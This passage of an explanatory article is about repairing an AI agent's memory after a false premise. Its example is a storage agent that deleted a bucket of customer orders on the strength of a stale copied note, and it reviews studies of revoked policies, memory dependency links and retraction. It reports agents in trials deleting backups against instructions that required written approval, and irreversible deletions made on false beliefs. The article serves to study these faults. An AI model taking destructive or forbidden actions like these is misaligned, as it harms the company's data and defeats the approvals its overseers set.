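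Staff who repair an agent's memory can easily act on a false premise themselves. They might delete ten notes because an engineer's report contradicts them, then learn that the report was wrong. They can reconsider the notes only if they kept the text and the reason for removing it.

### The note that outlives the page

Suppose the company corrects the wiki page and sets up orders-archive again, but nobody knows that the agent copied the page. A month later the disk passes 90 per cent. The agent looks in its memory directory first, finds M1, and may never search the wiki. A second loss is likely, because the agent deleted the bucket in 18 of the 20 invented replay runs in which it had the note but not the page.

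Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, measured how outdated conclusions left in memory affect an assistant's answers. The assistant received facts about invented suppliers and ports, some of them wrong, and stored the conclusions it drew. After the researchers corrected the facts, it answered 90.7 per cent of 462 questions correctly with an outdated conclusion still in memory, and 99.6 per cent once they removed that conclusion. When they replaced it with an unrelated statement of the same length, the assistant answered 99.1 per cent correctly, so the conclusion's content, rather than its length, lowered accuracy.

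The drop was larger on a public benchmark whose questions need several lookups in a row. In 38 cases where an update had made a stored intermediate answer wrong, GPT-5.6-luna got 55 per cent of the final questions right, compared with 92 per cent when it had stored no intermediate answer. In another 24 cases, the update left the intermediate answer correct, and storing it did not lower accuracy.

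Existing memory software rarely cleans up after a correction. In *MEMOREPAIR*, Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested six memory systems on records of agents' tool use and long tasks. After someone deleted, corrected or replaced a source, between 69.8 and 94.3 per cent of the affected items remained available to the agent.

### Deleting, marking, rolling back or adding a correction

Even someone who knows about M1 has to decide what to do with it.

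| Repair | Effect on M1 | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the note | It is gone | Evidence is lost, and any notes copied from M1 remain |
| Mark it as superseded | It stays in the store | The search may return it anyway |
| Roll back to a state before the agent wrote it | It is gone | So is every good note written since |
| Store a correction | It stays beside the correction | The agent may read only the old note |

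Marking a premise as revoked keeps the history, but the mark has no effect unless the search software applies it. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) gave five memory systems a revoked policy and its replacement, then asked an ordinary question. They passed the results to one of nine models, which chose between a safe and an unsafe action. Two systems, Graphiti by default and Mem0 with its usual filter switched off, returned the revoked policy with its status available to the software. Both ranked the old policy above the new one in every scenario. Agents took the unsafe action in 699 of 1,620 trials (43.1 per cent), and in none when the software filtered out revoked records.

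Telling the model to disregard superseded facts lowered the rate only to 37.2 per cent. The model received the two texts with nothing to show which was current, so it had to guess. In the scenario closest to the archive case, a revoked policy called for deleting all backups after a suspected breach, while the agent's instructions forbade this without a security chief's written approval. Agents chose to delete the backups in 46.1 per cent of trials.

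A memory system may also fail to mark a contradicted record. When Shen and colleagues supplied the policy change as plain text, Graphiti recorded the revocation in four of nine scenarios, Zep in six, and the other three systems in none. An investigator should therefore mark M1 by hand and then run a search to check whether M1 still comes up.

Rolling back works poorly in the archive case because the agent wrote M1 weeks before the deletion. Restoring the previous day's memory would bring the note back, and restoring an older copy would discard weeks of valid work. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) quantifies this kind of loss with an example. An agent's plan covers an implementation that may be finished, an audit receipt that may be valid, and a joint release that needs both. The four combinations of implementation and receipt status are equally likely.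 The loss is 1/4 for a mistake about either the implementation or the receipt, and 1/2 for a mistake about the release. The stored plan is correct until a notice invalidates the receipt.

- Leaving the plan unchanged then costs 1/4 on average.
- Correcting only the receipt costs nothing.
- Resetting both the receipt and the implementation costs 1/8, because half the time the agent repeats finished work.

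The reset fixes the audit and the release, so it would score as well as the targeted correction on a test of only those two.

A stored correction works best when it names both the old claim and the new one, such as "orders-archive holds customer orders; an earlier note listing it as scratch was wrong." It then works somewhat like a nogood, because an agent that finds the old claim in a forgotten document has a recorded reason to reject it. *PACMI* tests a related method, in which software responds to a question that assumes an outdated fact by showing the model both that fact and the current one. The model made 3 errors on 100 such questions with this check and 50 without it.

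The same experiments count against overwriting the old note in place. A system that rewrote its memories answered only 42 per cent of questions about the past correctly, whereas *PACMI* answered all of them correctly. For M1, the best repair is probably for the company to move the note and its history to an archive that the agent can't search, and to store the correction where the agent can search.

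### Following the links to what else was affected

Other notes may depend on M1 or on the page. When someone corrects a source, Zhao and colleagues' software follows recorded links to everything derived from it and makes all of it unavailable at once. The software then tries to rebuild each item from sources that are still valid, and returns it to use only if it and any affected items it draws on have passed a set of checks.

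Rebuilding takes computation, so the software chooses the set of items for which

total value − λ × total cost

is highest, where λ sets how heavily cost counts. The set must include every affected item that its members need for their own repair. Zhao and colleagues show that this reduces to a standard graph problem with an exact solution. Their method recovered at least 91 per cent as many items as trying to repair everything, at 57 to 76 per cent of the cost.

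It still left many items withdrawn. After corrections, it restored 45 per cent of the potentially repairable items in one dataset and 33 per cent in the other. After deletions, which left no replacement text to rebuild from, it restored 22 and 5 per cent. For a storage agent, forgetting too much is usually safer than acting on a false note, though the agent would also lose many useful notes.

With complete links, none of the affected items stayed available, which follows from the design. Removing 1 per cent of the links at random left 17.7 per cent of the affected items available, and removing 5 per cent left 61.8 per cent. A single missing link, such as the one from D1 to M1, can stop the correction from reaching anything beyond it.

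*PACMI* is less drastic. Each memory has one of four states: active, needs verification, historical only, or superseded. When new evidence replaces a record, PACMI marks that record as superseded and spreads the change along typed links. A memory that the old record supported becomes "needs verification", and a decision that used that memory becomes "historical only". If the company corrected D1, PACMI would mark M1 as needing verification and keep the old decision to delete as history. The agent could still retrieve M1, but with its state attached.

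The benchmark has 100 cases, each with three questions. *PACMI* made 3 errors on the 300 questions, while the best competing method made 29. Switching off the spread of states raised *PACMI*'s errors to 11, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.0574). The spread had little chance to matter in this test, because each case had only six older memories and the model usually had the new evidence anyway. Annotators also supplied the links, so the result doesn't show that software could find them in an agent's notes.

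*PACMI* also differs from Doyle's system in a way its benchmark could not test. If a memory has one discredited source and one sound source, a TMS leaves it in. *PACMI* spreads the change along every link to the memory and, if several changes reach it, applies the strongest. Under *PACMI*, the belief about tmp-exports would therefore need verification even though its tag is correct.

Such cases may be common. In the supplier experiment, only about a quarter of the conclusions downstream of a corrected fact needed repair. Chae and colleagues asked a language model to record only the memories that supported each conclusion. In the longest chains, the links it recorded reached about half of the downstream conclusions but at least 95 per cent of the wrong ones, because the model nearly always recorded a set of sources sufficient to force the conclusion, much like one of de Kleer's environments.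 The same number of random links reached only about two thirds of the wrong conclusions.

One of the models used about 100,000 tokens per episode to record the links but saved roughly 2,000 to 2,500 tokens of repair work. In the lookup benchmark, an update changed nearly every conclusion that depended on it, so little repair work could be avoided.

Software that keeps conclusions with a surviving source can also keep too many. In *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) trace the effects of a faulty memory but keep a step if at least one of its sources is unaffected. They acknowledge that this rule can preserve a plan for a trip's destination and budget when the surviving source covers only the destination. Doyle's notation avoids this mistake by distinguishing reasons that are needed together from reasons that are each sufficient alone.

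The rule would also fail in the archive case if the investigator reported only D1 as faulty and M1 had no write record. M1 would then count as an unaffected source, so the rule would keep the conclusion that the bucket is scratch.

### Telling a model that a reason no longer holds

Someone might tell a running agent that the wiki page is out of date instead of editing the store. Whether this works depends on how models respond when a reason has been withdrawn but is still in their context.

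Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, tested ten open-weight models in two stages. In the simplest task, the model must choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody does, the one with the highest score. B has priority, and every model correctly chooses B. The researchers then withdraw the statement about priority and repeat the question. B also has the highest score in half the cases, so the answer should change only in the other half.

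| Answers after the withdrawal | Correct when the answer should stay | Correct when it should change |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 46.7 per cent | 93.1 per cent |
| Short written reasoning first | 74.5 per cent | 91.8 per cent |

The models often dropped the conclusion along with the reason. In some of their written reasoning they excluded B, as if losing priority disqualified it. Two tests of logical inference showed the same weakness. In a test about tracking changes over time, immediate answers were less accurate when the answer should change, at 56.4 per cent against 64.5 per cent otherwise.

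Asking models to review the remaining evidence raised accuracy on the unchanged answers by only 3.2 percentage points on average across the four tasks. Training on a task raised this accuracy by 31.5 to 53.2 points on that task, but training on the priority task added only 2 to 6 points on the others. The largest model had 32 billion parameters and the answers came from short fixed lists, so a leading commercial agent may well do better.

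If someone told the storage agent that the page was out of date, M1 would still support the deletion. An agent with this bias might drop the conclusion anyway and save the orders by luck. It might also stop clearing tmp-exports, even though it still has a good reason to clear it. It seems safer to repair the store and start a new session, because the withdrawn text and the agent's earlier conclusion both stay in the context of a running one.

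### Actions that a retraction leaves in place

When a TMS withdraws the belief that orders-archive is scratch, it labels the node "delete the bucket" out, meaning that the program no longer has a reason to delete the bucket. If the bucket has already been deleted, this does not restore the company's orders.

*MemTX* (2026) treats beliefs and actions differently when it makes repairs. When someone revokes a record, the software also revokes beliefs derived from it and sets derived summaries aside until it can rebuild them. For a tool action, it logs an obligation to compensate if the action is reversible, and otherwise records an irreversible effect. If an agent paid a refund because of a false note about eligibility, correcting the note doesn't recover the money, but staff can see from the log that they have a payment to deal with.

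Each tool's designation is fixed, but reversibility can change with time. A refund may be reversible until it settles. If the storage provider keeps deleted buckets for a week, the company can restore the orders on the second day but not on the tenth. Staff should therefore start recovering the data before they investigate the memory, as long as they save the records first.

### Checking the repair

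The investigator can test a repair by restoring the state from the morning of the incident, loading the corrected page and memory, and running the agent again, but a single good run is weak evidence. Wang and colleagues applied repair methods to 150 constructed cases in which a faulty memory had led to a wrong answer. For each case that a method fixed, they loaded the repaired memory into a fresh copy of the agent and repeated the last request.

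| Repair | Wrong answer fixed | Failure returned in fixed cases | Good memories kept | Model calls per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the whole memory | 40.7 per cent | 19.7 per cent | 0 per cent | 4.0 |
| Delete every memory the agent had retrieved | 34.0 per cent | 43.1 per cent | 78.9 per cent | 4.1 |
| Let a model judge what to repair | 77.3 per cent | 12.1 per cent | 100 per cent | 9.8 |
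| Follow the links and redo the affected steps | 85.3 per cent | 26.6 per cent | 100 per cent | 5.7 |
| Make the same memory changes but redo nearly every step | 84.0 per cent | 7.1 per cent | 100 per cent | 24.0 |

Following the links fixed the most answers, but the failure came back in more than a quarter of those cases. For stale memories, the fault most like an outdated wiki page, the figure was 78.1 per cent. The method also started with a list of the faulty memories, which an investigator has to work out.

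For the storage agent, 20 runs without a deletion would be encouraging, but the deletion rate could still be almost 14 per cent. It takes about 300 runs without a deletion to show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 per cent. The investigator should also put M1 back for a few runs as a control, to confirm that the agent still deletes the bucket without the repair.

The agent also has to remain useful. A correction worded too broadly, such as "never delete buckets", would pass every rerun of the incident but let the disk fill up. Lin and colleagues recommend judging a repair by its effect on the target task, its effect on other uses of the memory, and its cost. They also recommend a separate limit on how much worse each other use may become, because an average could hide serious damage to one of them. For the retailer, tests of these other uses might include clearing tmp-exports,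 answering a question from an unrelated note, and reporting what the agent's memory contained on the day of the deletion.
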